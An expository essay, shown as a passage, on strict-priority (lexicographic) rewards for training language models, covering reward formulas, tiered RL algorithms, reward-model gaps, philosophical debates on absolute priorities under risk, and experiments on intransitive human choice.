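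Hausner's theorem covers a single choice, whereas an agent that searches the web or edits code makes many in a row. Shakerinava and colleagues extend the theorem to sequences with one more axiom, memorylessness. It requires that past events don't affect which future is better, except that some events end the process. The utility of an event *e* followed by a future τ is then

*u*(*e*, then τ) = *r*(*e*) + Γ(*e*) *u*(τ)

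Here *r*(*e*) is a list of rewards, one for each tier. Γ(*e*) is a table of multipliers that generalizes the usual discount on future rewards. With two tiers, the equation becomes

*u*₁ = *r*₁ + γ₁ × (future *u*₁)

*u*₂ = *r*₂ + *k* × (future *u*₁) + γ₂ × (future *u*₂)

What happens in the top tier can affect the total in the tier below, but the lower tier never affects the top one.

The paper also treats a special case in which one outcome is so bad that any chance of it, however small, outweighs everything else. The intended example is a serious safety failure. If a wrong answer takes that role, every wrong answer has utility (−1, 0) and a right answer of quality *q* has utility (0, *q*). A policy's expected utility is then

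(accuracy − 1, accuracy × average quality of its right answers)

The second entry is the same quantity that a gated reward adds to accuracy. Adding it allows a trade between the two, whereas strict priority uses it only to break ties between policies with equal accuracy.

Tiers preserve some convenient features of ordinary reinforcement learning. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that if the future is discounted, some fixed, non-random policy is best from every starting point. This can fail when a developer instead sets a constraint, such as "maximize quality while keeping accuracy above 70%". The best policy may then require randomness and may depend on where the agent starts.

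### Priority among responses, but not among policies

Most developers nevertheless use one number, because standard training algorithms need no changes to handle it. With a yes-or-no checker and a quality score from 0 to 1, they could use

R = *c* + 0.1*q*

This reward gives every correct response at least 1 and every wrong one at most 0.1, so it achieves priority among responses. Priority among policies is a stronger requirement because any increase in the probability of being correct must outweigh any gain on secondary goals.

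Suppose policy A is right 70% of the time with an average quality of 0.2, while policy B is right 68% of the time with an average quality of 0.9. Their expected rewards are

A: 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.72

B: 0.68 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.77

Training favours B, which is wrong more often, even though every right response still outscores every wrong one.

A gate narrows the difference without reversing it. If the quality figures apply to each policy's right answers, the reward *c* + 0.1 × *c* × *q* gives

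A: 0.70 × (1 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.714

B: 0.68 × (1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.741

The trade can be far larger than two percentage points. The table compares a policy that is always right but has the worst possible quality with one that has the best possible quality and is right with probability *p*. The last column shows the value of *p* at which both policies earn the same reward.

| Reward | Always right, worst quality | Right with probability *p*, best quality | Equal when *p* is |
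|---|---|---|---|
| 11*c* + *q*, with *q* from 0 to 10 | 11 | 11*p* + 10 | 9% |
| *c* + *c* × *q*, with *q* from 0 to 1 | 1 | 2*p* | 50% |
| *c* + 0.1*q*, with *q* from 0 to 1 | 1 | *p* + 0.1 | 90% |
| Bands of ±0.05 around 0 and 1 | 0.95 | *p* + 0.05 | 90% |

All four rewards put every right response above every wrong one. The weight of 11 was large enough for the divisor example, yet with that reward a policy that is wrong nine times out of ten in perfect prose earns more than one that is always right and badly written. (The row for bands treats the scores as fixed, although in practice they depend on the other responses in the group.)

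How small must the weight be to restore priority? Call it *w*. In the example, A earns more than B when

0.70 + 0.2*w* > 0.68 + 0.9*w*

which means that *w* must be below 0.02 / 0.7, or about 0.029. With the gate, the limit is 0.02 / (0.68 × 0.9 − 0.70 × 0.2), or about 0.042.

If there are finitely many policies, some weight works for all of them. Let δ be the smallest difference in accuracy between any two policies that aren't tied. Average quality can differ by at most 1, so if *w* is positive and below δ, no gain in quality can outweigh a loss of accuracy, and quality still decides exact ties. This holds with or without a gate. For example, if every policy gives one fixed answer to each of 1,000 equally weighted questions, accuracy changes in steps of 0.001, so any positive weight below 0.001 works.

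A language model has infinitely many possible policies. The model samples its responses, and the probabilities shift smoothly as training adjusts the parameters, so two policies can differ in accuracy by as little as you like. Suppose quality has a weight of 0.001, and two policies are right 70% and 69.95% of the time, with average qualities of 0.2 and 0.9. The less accurate policy loses 0.0005 on correctness and gains 0.0007 on quality, so it gets the higher reward. A smaller weight would rank this pair correctly but fail on a pair closer in accuracy. Debreu's proof applies here too, because accuracy can take any value in a range. No formula that combines a policy's accuracy and average quality into one number can rank all policies with correctness strictly first.

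A small weight may still come close to the best policy under strict priority. Suppose the highest accuracy a model can reach with average quality *q* is 0.70 − 0.1*q*². With the reward *c* + *wq*, the best choice is *q* = 5*w*, which lowers accuracy by 2.5*w*². At a weight of 0.1, the model reaches a quality of 0.5 and an accuracy of 67.5%. At 0.01, accuracy rises to 69.975%, but quality falls to 0.05. Cutting the weight to a tenth reduces the loss of accuracy to a hundredth, but it also removes 90% of the quality that the secondary score was meant to encourage. Under strict priority, the best choice is 70% accuracy and a quality of zero. Shakerinava and colleagues show the same difference with a route past a danger zone. A penalty for time spent in the zone can produce a short route that cuts through it, while strict priority for safety produces a route around it.

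Some developers enforce the order later, when they combine the advantages of several rewards. Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, tackle the problem that arose with GDPO, where adding separately rescaled rewards can favour a wrong response. Lowering the weight makes this rarer but can't exclude it. Their method, PAPO, computes an advantage for each goal and adds the two when they have the same sign. When the signs differ, it shrinks the advantage for correctness instead. Leaving out a tiny constant, the rule is

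A = A_c × [1 − tanh(*w* × |A_q| / |A_c|)]

where A_c is the advantage for correctness and A_q the one for quality. For positive numbers, tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so the factor in square brackets stays above zero and the sign of A_c survives. Suppose a wrong response has A_c = −0.5 and A_q = 2, with a weight of 0.5. The plain sum is +0.5, which would make the wrong response more likely. PAPO gives about −0.02. In experiments across several domains and models, PAPO consistently did best on the primary goal and stayed competitive on the secondary one.

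The rule protects the order of responses, but it still doesn't secure priority among policies. Imagine 16 responses to one prompt, 8 clear and 8 terse. Of the clear ones 3 are right, and of the terse ones 5 are right. All the separate advantages are then +1 or −1. At a weight of 0.5, PAPO gives these totals:

| Response | Number | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and right | 3 | 1.50 |
| Terse and right | 5 | 0.54 |
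| Clear and wrong | 5 | −0.54 |
| Terse and wrong | 3 | −1.50 |

Every right response ranks above every wrong one, yet the average advantage is about +0.23 for clear responses and −0.23 for terse ones. If the model can choose a style but can't tell in advance whether its answer will be right, training moves it towards the clear style, which is right less often.

### Training the tiers in sequence

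Another approach keeps the goals separate during training. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) describes two families of algorithms that do this. In one, the agent learns a separate estimate of each action's long-run reward for each tier. To choose an action, it keeps only those within a tolerance τ of the best on the top tier, then narrows these to the ones within τ of the best on the next tier, and so on down.

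Skalse and colleagues prove that this procedure reaches a policy that is optimal in the strict order, but one condition is that τ be smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions. They note that developers generally can't know that difference beforehand. Setting a fixed weight has the same problem, because it depends on the smallest gap in accuracy. If τ is too large, the eventual loss on the top tier is at most τ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, a tolerance of 0.01 could reduce total reward by up to 1 point.

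The other family adjusts the policy's parameters directly, as language-model training does. The algorithm improves the top goal until progress stops and records the level reached. It then improves the next goal under the constraint that the top one stays within τ of that level. To enforce this, it weights the top goal by a multiplier, which it raises whenever performance on that goal falls below the limit. The algorithm is therefore maximizing a weighted sum at any moment, but the weights change with performance on the top goal. In practice, it works on all the goals at once, with slower updates for lower-priority ones.

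Skalse and colleagues tested both families on small simulated tasks with safety as the top tier. In a cart-balancing task, the algorithms that adjust the policy directly kept safety penalties especially low and earned less reward as a result. In a task that involved driving through a busy intersection, none of the methods had noticeably fewer collisions than random driving. The tiered algorithms still got better at reaching the destination, although that goal had lower priority. On problems beyond its ability, a correctness-first language model might similarly learn to improve its writing without getting more answers right.

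Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, are more critical of earlier algorithms. They call these algorithms heuristics without theoretical guarantees, because the Bellman equation, which calculates the value of a situation from the values of the situations that can follow, doesn't apply. This doesn't contradict the proofs by Shakerinava and colleagues, which concern an exact strict order rather than one with thresholds. A threshold treats all totals above a certain level as equally good. Whether an agent will clear it depends on the reward it has already collected, so the value of its present situation isn't enough to decide what to do next.

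Qiu, Wang and colleagues, in *LPPG-RL*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, avoid thresholds by working with gradients. A goal's gradient is the direction of parameter change that improves it fastest. Let *g*₁ be the gradient for accuracy and *g*₂ the one for quality. If a step along *g*₂ would lower accuracy, meaning that *g*₁ · *g*₂ is negative, the algorithm removes the harmful part and moves along

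*d* = *g*₂ − (*g*₁ · *g*₂ / |*g*₁|²) *g*₁

For instance, if *g*₁ = (1, 0) and *g*₂ = (−1, 2), the result is (0, 2). A small step in that direction improves quality but leaves accuracy almost unchanged. To improve accuracy as well, the algorithm randomly selects how many tiers to include at each update, counting from the top. When it includes only one, it trains on accuracy alone.

The tests used a simulated agent that had to stay on a map, avoid an obstacle and reach one or two goals, in that order of priority. LPPG-RL completed every subtask in all three versions of the environment. The comparison algorithm from Skalse and colleagues failed to avoid the obstacle in all three, although it earned more for reaching the main goal (740 points against 427 in the simplest version). Tercan and Prabhu's algorithm failed on the obstacle once and on the lowest-priority goal twice. These environments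 are far simpler than the tasks language models perform.

*SPA* (2025) applies strict priority to language models, putting harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. According to the paper, fully optimizing harmlessness before starting on helpfulness is infeasible, so the method approximates the order by building pairs of better and worse responses and fine-tuning the model on them.

All of these methods need some tolerance because of sampling error. A developer would need about 6.7 million independent responses from each policy to tell an accuracy of 70% from one of 69.95% with reasonable confidence (a difference of two standard errors).

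### Inferring tiers from choices

A tolerance for small differences in accuracy can make pairwise comparisons circular. Suppose policies X, Y and Z have accuracies of 70.0%, 69.4% and 68.8%, Y is clearer than X, and Z is clearer than Y. If a judge treats accuracy differences below one point as ties and breaks ties by clarity, Y beats X and Z beats Y. But X beats Z on accuracy, because they differ by 1.2 points, so no single score can reproduce all three results.

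Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, use a similar circle to show that tiers with tolerances can describe choices that one reward function can't. Their method, LORI, starts from a record of choices and infers the reward function for each tier, the order of the tiers and the tolerances. In tier *i*, the probability that A counts as significantly better than B is

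Pᵢ(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ(*r*ᵢ(A) − *r*ᵢ(B) − εᵢ)))

The tolerance εᵢ is the reward difference at which this probability reaches one half, and αᵢ measures how consistent the choices are. If neither option is significantly better, the decision passes to the next tier. With a single tier and no tolerance, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

In a simulation of cancer treatment, the top goal was to keep patients' white blood cell counts above a safe level, and the second was to shrink the tumour. LORI correctly predicted 92.4% of new preferences, compared with 89.1% for a single reward fitted to the same kind of data. The simulated preferences had two tiers by design, so the result shows only that LORI can find tiers when they exist.

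Hüyük and colleagues also applied the method to records of 3,942 livers that became available for transplant in the United States, comparing how urgently patients needed a transplant with how many extra days of life it would give them. In the single-reward model, one day of need was worth about 1.6 days of benefit, however large the difference in need. LORI put need in the top tier, with a tolerance of about 64 days. When the difference in need was below 60 days, need and benefit traded off at an almost constant rate, but once it passed 65 days, almost no benefit could make up for it. This fits American practice, in which the sickest patients get the first offer and their doctors may decline an organ to wait for a more suitable one.

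Reward models for language models usually have no tiers. Developers fit one Bradley–Terry score, which creates a problem if judges really do put correctness strictly first. Every comparison between a right and a wrong response then goes to the right one. If *g* is the gap between their scores, the loss on such a pair is

log(1 + exp(−*g*))

The loss is 0.127 at a gap of 2, 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10. It keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap minimizes it, and training widens the gap until the developer stops or a penalty on large scores halts the growth. The gradient shrinks roughly as exp(−*g*), so with plain gradient updates the gap grows about as fast as the logarithm of the number of updates. Its final size therefore depends on how long training lasts as well as on the judges' preferences.

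Even a few mistakes by the judges make the best-fitting gap between right and wrong responses finite. If they choose the wrong response once in 1,000 comparisons, the gap is log(999), or about 6.9. Suppose the same judges prefer the clearer of two right answers 73% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1. A policy trained on these scores could then lose up to 1/6.9, or about 14 percentage points, of accuracy in exchange for that gain in clarity and still score higher on average. If the judges erred only once in a million comparisons, the gap would be 13.8, and the policy could still lose about 7 points. The judges never expressed either exchange rate, because they compared single responses, not policies.

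## Is strict priority reasonable when correctness is uncertain?

A language model has to choose a style before anyone knows whether its answer will be right, and that choice can slightly raise or lower the chance of a right answer. Under strict priority among policies, any such shift decides which policy ranks higher, however small the shift is, and this violates the continuity axiom. Hausner's theorem shows that preferences without continuity can still be orderly, so the case against strict priority rests on the choices it would require, not on the violation alone.

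### The continuity objection

The argument has four premises.

1. Whatever style a model chooses, its answer is right only with some probability.
2. Strict priority among policies makes any difference in that probability decisive, whatever happens to secondary quality.
3. Some differences are tiny. One policy might give explanations that users can follow, while another gives bare answers and is right one more time in a million.
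4. It would be unreasonable to give up the explanations for that gain.

If all four are true, strict priority among policies sometimes requires an unreasonable choice.

A model that samples its words gives at least a tiny probability to wrong continuations, even when the question is 7 × 8, so it is hard to deny that correctness is uncertain. A defender of strict priority might do better to accept the trade of clarity for slightly more correctness. Over a billion questions, the bare policy would get 1,000 more right, which matters. But users couldn't follow its billion answers, and some of them would have caught a mistake by reading the working. The trade still looks bad if the extra errors are ordinary ones, like a miscounted divisor, but it looks different if each error would kill someone.

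Uncertainty about correctness doesn't count against putting correctness first when ranking responses. When a trainer compares a terse right answer with a clearly written wrong one, the checker has already labelled both, so the trainer has no probabilities to weigh.

### Lower tiers that never count

Strict priority among policies also means that the lower tiers almost never affect which policy is chosen. Shakerinava and colleagues treat a special case in which any chance of one disaster outweighs everything else, so other merits count only between gambles with exactly equal chances of avoiding it. In their example, an agent on a small map finds two equally dangerous routes and takes the more rewarding one. The routes tie only because the map gives several squares the same 10% risk. When accuracies can take any value in a range, two of them are almost never exactly equal.

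Measuring accuracy on a finite test brings back only a few ties. If two policies are each right exactly 70% of the time and their errors are independent, they would get the same score on 1,000 questions only about 2% of the time. The rest of the time, the policy that scored higher by chance would be preferred, regardless of quality.

A strict ranking of policies is therefore nearly the same as a ranking by accuracy alone. The main exception is a choice that can't affect correctness. For example, if a model settles its final answer in private reasoning before writing the explanation, how it explains the answer doesn't change the chance that the answer is right. Individual responses, however, tie on correctness so often that a small tie-breaker can dominate training.

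The philosopher John Rawls, who coined the term "lexical priority", thought a strict order workable only if the higher principle sets a definite requirement that a society can meet, because otherwise the lower principles never come into play. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), his first principle requires equal basic rights, and his second allows inequalities only if they benefit everyone, especially the least advantaged. A society can secure equal rights and then turn to the distribution of wealth, but it can never finish maximizing happiness. The goal "be right as often as possible" is similarly open-ended, whereas a model can meet the requirement "be right at least 95% of the time".

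### What moral philosophers do about small risks

Some moral theories forbid certain acts, such as punishing an innocent person, no matter how much good they would do. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three answers to how such a theory should treat an act that might be of the forbidden kind.

One answer is a zero-tolerance policy, under which any chance of a violation outweighs every lesser good. This policy is the counterpart of strict priority. Huemer objects that almost any act has some chance of being forbidden. Anything you do today might break a promise you have forgotten, so under zero tolerance an absolute duty to keep promises would make every act wrong.

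Maximal tolerance applies the priority only when a violation is certain. Huemer objects that almost nothing is certain, so the priority would never matter in practice. This is a serious problem for a person deciding what to do, but a much smaller one for a trainer who scores responses after a checker has labelled them.

The remaining answer is to set a threshold probability above which the prohibition is absolute and below which the benefits can count. Jackson and Smith, in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), test this with two skiers, each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. The theory permits killing a deliberate attacker but absolutely forbids killing someone who poses a threat innocently, and the marksman can't tell which the skiers are. Suppose each has an independent 4% chance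 of being innocent and the threshold is 5%. The theory allows the marksman to shoot either skier but forbids shooting both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%. If the theory instead judges each shot separately, it allows killing both skiers with two bullets but forbids killing both with one, which seems absurd.

A limit on errors has the same problem. If a response makes 20 independent claims and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, every claim passes a 5% limit, but the response has an 18% chance of containing at least one error. The developer must decide whether the limit applies to a claim, a response or a whole conversation.

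The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a reply by Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, who apply the threshold separately to each person at risk. The marksman may then shoot both skiers, since neither faces too high a risk of being wronged. Huemer responds with the case of a soldier who can end a war either by shooting a man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent or by launching a missile at one of ten cities, chosen at random. The missile is certain to kill a million innocent people, but a 10% threshold allows it because each resident's risk is only 10%, while the same threshold forbids the shot. Similarly, if we set a 5% limit on each question, we would accept a model that is wrong 4.9% of the time on each of a million questions and so makes 49,000 errors on average. We would reject a model that is wrong 5.1% of the time on one question and never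 on the rest.

Other philosophers have tried to save lexical priority by changing the decision theory. Martin Smith begins *How to Model Lexical Priority* with the flaw in infinite penalties. If a death is infinitely bad, a medicine with a 20% chance of killing the patient is no worse than one with a 1% chance, because infinity times any positive probability is infinity. Likewise, an infinite penalty for wrong answers would give a model that errs 40% of the time the same score as one that errs 1% of the time.

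Measuring deaths and headaches on separate dimensions fixes this, but it still forbids driving to the pharmacy for a friend's headache pills, because the drive could end in a fatal accident. Martin Smith therefore also ignores negligible risks, an idea he takes from Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2017).

It is hard to say which risks are negligible. Suppose a rule ignores any outcome with a probability below 1 in 5 million, and someone is handed one of 10 million identical pills, one of which is poisoned. The rule ignores the chance that they get the poisoned pill. But if each pill counts as a separate outcome, the rule must ignore the harmless ones too, which leaves nothing to evaluate. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) calls this dependence on how outcomes are divided "partition sensitivity". It would matter for language models, because almost any long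 response has a tiny probability of appearing word for word. Martin Smith proposes calling a risk negligible when the outcome would be sufficiently abnormal, whatever its probability.

*Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach, 2019) keeps ordinary expected utility but limits the total value of the lesser goods. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saving lives can add at most 100 units of utility in total, and killing an innocent person subtracts 1,000. No number of lives saved can then justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, but enough of them can justify a risk of up to 10%. The reward *c* + 0.1*q* has the same structure, so it can favour a loss of up to 10 percentage points of accuracy but never a certain error.

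*Absolutism and its Limits* argues against bounding lesser goods in this way. Martin Smith points out that if the total badness of headaches has a ceiling, each additional sufferer must count for less than the one before. Reward models mostly avoid this problem because the ceiling on *q* applies to each response separately, so every user's clarity counts equally. But then, as with the reward 11*c* + *q*, enough clarity across many responses can outweigh an error in another.

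### Which errors are bad enough to come first?

Violating continuity is easier to defend when an outcome really is so bad that no benefit could justify risking it. Shakerinava and colleagues call their axiom for such cases Safety First. It ranks any gamble with a chance of disaster, however small, below every gamble without one.

Human extinction is the usual candidate for an outcome whose avoidance deserves strict priority. Stefánsson, in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, shows how demanding strict priority would be even there. Before the Large Hadron Collider's test run in 2008, a few critics feared that it might create a black hole and destroy humanity. The CERN physicists who ran it had excellent reasons to dismiss the idea, but Stefánsson doubts that they could be 100% certain. Under strict priority, the slightest remaining doubt would have been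 enough to stop the experiment, whatever its benefits.

Ordinary wrong answers are poor candidates for strict priority. In the version of the theory that covers sequences of events, a disaster ends the process and nothing afterwards matters, but someone who gets a wrong count of the divisors of 360 can check it or ask again. The axiom also treats all disasters as equally bad. A checker does the same when it gives a zero to a miscount, a tenfold error in a drug dose and a command that erases the only copy of a company's records, although these errors differ enormously in severity. Even a potentially fatal error may not warrant strict priority, since people accept a small risk of death for convenience when they drive to a shop.

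If every wrong answer did count as a disaster and "I don't know" counted as safe, the best model would never answer anything. It would have no chance of being wrong, so it would outrank every model that sometimes is. (A top tier that counts right answers instead pushes a model towards guessing.)

A developer could reserve the top tier for preventing a few irreversible harms and let ordinary correctness trade off against other goals below it. For example, Shakerinava and colleagues suggest using strict priority to keep an AI system inside a restricted environment. They acknowledge that strict priority suits only goals that can't be traded off, and that such goals may be less common in practice.

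Strict priority also has a practical defence. The precautionary principle calls for action against serious threats without waiting for scientific certainty. Stefánsson reports that the philosophers Bartha, DesRoches and Steel defend a strict version of it, partly because it can produce better decisions when nobody can determine the probabilities. That is a good reason to use a strict rule for rare and irreversible harms, but a weaker reason to use one for correctness, because a developer can measure accuracy on thousands of questions.

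### Counting correctness only up to a target

Stefánsson's earlier paper *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* identifies two ways to soften a strict rule, which are to ignore risks below a threshold or to overlook small differences in risk. For correctness, the threshold becomes a cap. Accuracy counts strictly up to a target, such as 95%, and then the next goal takes over. Each policy gets the pair

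(the lower of its accuracy and 0.95, average quality)

and the developer ranks the pairs lexicographically. The ranking is transitive, because each policy has a fixed pair that doesn't depend on its rivals. The cap also meets Rawls's condition, since a model can reach the target and let the lower tier come into play.

But the value of accuracy jumps at the target. If the target is 95%, a policy with 95.0% accuracy and a quality of 1 beats one with 94.9% accuracy and a quality of 9, so the continuity objection still applies in full below the target. Extra accuracy above the target has no value, so a policy with 95.0% accuracy and a quality of 2 beats one with 99.9% accuracy and a quality of 1, although it makes 50 times as many errors. Sampling error makes the jump harder to defend. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error at 95% accuracy is about 0.7 percentage points, and a model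 whose true accuracy is exactly at the target has about an even chance of passing.

A cap has a less obvious defect, which strict priority doesn't share. Suppose that on easy questions a terse style is right 100% of the time with a quality of 1, while a clear style is right 95% of the time with a quality of 2. Both reach the target, so the clear style wins. Now add an equal number of hard questions, on which the model behaves the same way whichever style it uses for the easy ones and is right 90% of the time. Overall accuracy falls to 95% with the terse style and 92.5% with the clear one, so only the terse style reaches the target, and it wins. This violates the independence axiom, because adding hard questions that the choice of style doesn't affect has changed which style is best for the easy ones.

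Blurring the target either leaves the jump in place or causes other problems. Stefánsson imagines a government that would accept *x* − 1 intensive-care patients for a large enough economic gain but treats *x* patients as a catastrophe. It is about to reject a lockdown when its least trusted expert predicts *x* patients. Because strict priority acts on any chance of a catastrophe, no economic gain can now justify staying open, though a large enough gain could have if the expert had predicted one patient fewer.

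If no single patient makes the difference, then for a large enough gain the government should accept one more patient, then another, until the number is plainly catastrophic. It should then prefer the policy it started with, so its preferences are circular. It could avoid this by refusing to choose in borderline cases, but then it couldn't act at all.

### Ignoring small differences

A margin, which tiered-learning researchers call slack, can make pairwise comparisons circular, as the earlier tolerance of one percentage point did. The three policies below illustrate the problems this circularity causes and what avoiding it requires.

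| Policy | Accuracy | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.700 | 3 |
| Y | 0.715 | 2 |
| Z | 0.730 | 1 |

With a margin of 0.02, X beats Y and Y beats Z on quality, but Z beats X on accuracy. (The psychologist Amos Tversky found similar circles in people's choices.)

A developer who replaced the current model whenever a rival beat it would cycle from Z to Y to X and back to Z. If Z were not there to return to, accuracy could fall much further. If each new model were 1.5 points less accurate than the last and one quality point better, ten replacements would lower accuracy by 15 points, even though every comparison treated accuracy as tied.

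The developer can avoid the circle by measuring the margin from the most accurate policy available. With all three available, that policy is Z, at 0.730. Only Y and Z are within the margin, and the developer chooses Y for its higher quality. If Z becomes unavailable, Y is the most accurate, at 0.715. X is now within the margin, and the developer chooses it for its higher quality. Removing Z, which the developer wasn't going to choose, changes the choice from Y to X. This violates contraction consistency, which requires an acceptable option to remain acceptable when other options are removed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this condition among the axioms behind expected utility.

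Fixed bins make the ranking transitive and independent of which policies are available. If accuracies from 0.70 up to 0.72 count as equal, and likewise from 0.72 up to 0.74, Z comes first, then X, then Y. But fixed bins also bring back the jump, because accuracies of 0.7199 and 0.7201 fall into different bins and no gain in quality can make up for the difference.

### Setting an exchange rate

Huemer recommends replacing lexical priority with finite weights. If a reason has weight *W* when it certainly applies, it has weight *p* × *W* when it applies with probability *p*. Suppose turning a wrong answer into a right one is worth *W* points of quality. A one-in-a-million increase in accuracy is then worth *W* / 1,000,000 points, so it outweighs one point of quality only if *W* is above a million. A developer can refuse to give up a point of quality for that increase with only a rough idea of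 *W*.

When the options are closer, the choice depends on how much accuracy a point of quality is worth. Moving from Z to Y, or from Y to X, lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points and raises quality by one point. X is therefore best if a point of quality is worth more than 1.5 points of accuracy, and Z is best if it is worth less. The table shows the best option under each rule.

| Rule | Choice from X, Y and Z | Choice from X and Y |
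|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | Z | Y |
| Cap at 71% accuracy | Y | Y |
| Margin of 0.02, compared in pairs | None (circle) | X |
| Margin of 0.02 from the best | Y | X |
| One quality point worth 1 point of accuracy | Z | Y |
| One quality point worth 2 points of accuracy | X | X |

A finite exchange rate between correctness and quality never produces a circle or a jump, and removing a policy that wasn't going to win never changes the choice. But the rate is hard to set, because the size of a quality point depends on how the developer built the scale, and the harm from an error varies between users. A wrong divisor count does little harm to someone who plans to check it, while a wrong dose may seriously harm a patient who follows it. A single rate for every prompt will therefore be badly wrong for some prompts.

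Existing preference data mostly compare single responses, so a developer would have to ask users to choose between an assistant that is right 700 times in 1,000 and gives explanations they can follow, and one that is right 730 times but gives only answers. For each kind of task, the replies would probably give only a range for how many points of accuracy a point of quality is worth. If the whole range is below 1.5, Z is still the clear choice. If the range includes 1.5, the developer has to make a judgement.

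Using a cap or a margin still means judging how much accuracy matters relative to other qualities. With a cap at 95%, no gain in other qualities can make up for lost accuracy below the target, and any accuracy above it counts for nothing. A margin of 0.02 ignores a loss of 1.9 points but lets nothing outweigh a loss of 2.1 points. These trade-offs are harder to defend than ones based on a rough estimate.

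## Do people put correctness strictly first?

Many reward models learn from people's comparisons of responses. If those people put correctness strictly first, a model that reproduces their choices should rank right answers above wrong ones without any gate or band. If they weigh correctness against other qualities, a designer who imposes a strict order overrules them. Psychologists have looked for strict priorities since the 1960s, mostly in choices between small gambles, and have found little sign that people usually choose this way. Their methods would work just as well on choices between AI answers.

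### Choices that go in circles

Some people may put one attribute first but treat small differences in it as ties, a rule psychologists call a lexicographic semiorder. Following it can lead a person to choose in a circle, just as a margin for accuracy produced a circle among policies X, Y and Z. The search for people who follow this rule began with *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969), which used choices designed to produce a circle in anyone who did.

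The first experiment used five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. Each step added 1/24 to the chance and took 25 cents off the prize. Cards showed the chance as the black part of a disc, without numbers, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay. Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who tended to choose the bigger prize between neighbouring gambles but the better odds between the two extremes. Each of the eight chose between the gambles in every pair 20 times over five weekly sessions.

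Six of the eight made circular choices, and for five of them the pattern was too strong to be explained by chance. One student took the bigger prize in 75% to 85% of the choices between neighbouring gambles, but took the better odds in 85% of the choices between the two most extreme gambles. Because these eight were screened, they are a poor guide to people in general. When Tversky gave the same gambles to 36 new students without screening, 13 met the criterion for likely circular choices, and only 6 did when the steps in probability were twice as large.

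The second experiment is closer to judging responses, because students were told which criterion mattered most. They chose between college applicants from charts of intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky told them that ability would naturally matter most, that the other two had some value, and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. Of 36 students, 15 passed a similar screening and returned to judge five applicants, whose scores were spaced to suit each student's apparent margin. When choosing between the two least able applicants, who differed little in ability, they picked the less able but more stable and sociable one in 39 of 45 choices. Between the most and least able applicants, they picked the more able one in 43 of 45.

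About 31% of the possible triples of applicants formed a circle, compared with roughly 20% expected if the students' underlying preferences had been transitive. None of the students had noticed, and a few denied it and asked to see the record.

Choosing in a circle doesn't prove that someone refuses to make trade-offs. Tversky points out that a person who weighs every attribute in every choice, and gives none strict priority, can also choose in a circle if large differences count disproportionately. Suppose one step in ability is worth 1 point, four steps are worth 10, and each step in the other qualities is worth 2. Between neighbours, the person picks the applicant who is better in the other qualities, by 2 points to 1. Between applicants four steps apart, the person picks the one with more ability, by 10 points to 8.

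It's also possible that many of these circular preferences don't exist. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reexamine Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and argue that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preference is lacking. One difficulty is that pooled choices can form a circle even when no individual's preferences do. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, give an example with three groups of equal size. The first group prefers A to C and C to E, the second prefers E to A and A to C, and the third prefers C to E and E to A, all transitively. Two thirds of people then prefer A to C, two thirds prefer C to E, and two thirds prefer E to A. A reward model trained on many raters' votes could be given the same circle, which it couldn't reproduce by assigning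 each option a single score.

Birnbaum and Gutierrez repeated the gambles with 417 students, and with another 327 who saw prizes 100 times as large. Each student faced every pair twice, which makes it possible to estimate how often people simply slip. If someone chooses against their real preference with probability *e*, they will give different answers on the two occasions with probability

2*e*(1 − *e*)

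A reversal rate of 32%, for example, implies that *e* is 0.2. After allowing for such slips, Birnbaum and Gutierrez estimated that about 5% of the first group and 1% of the second had circular preferences among the three gambles they analysed most closely. Most students ranked the gambles by the chance of winning. Even by Tversky's looser criterion, only 8% or 9% appeared to have circular preferences, compared with 36% of his unscreened students.

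These students had seen the chances as numbers. Birnbaum and Gutierrez suspected that this explained the difference, so they ran a second experiment with discs. Circular preferences were slightly more common when the discs had no numbers, but they were still rare. Some of Tversky's students may have treated neighbouring gambles as equal because they couldn't see which had the better odds, rather than because they had a rule of ignoring small differences.

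### A rule that predicts most majorities

*The Priority Heuristic* (Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2006) argues that people make choices without trade-offs. It proposes that people facing two gambles with possible gains go through up to three steps.

1. Compare the lowest prizes. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize on offer (rounded to a convenient number such as 20, 50 or 100), take the gamble with the better lowest prize.
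2. Otherwise, compare the chances of getting the lowest prize. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble with the smaller chance.
3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the larger top prize.

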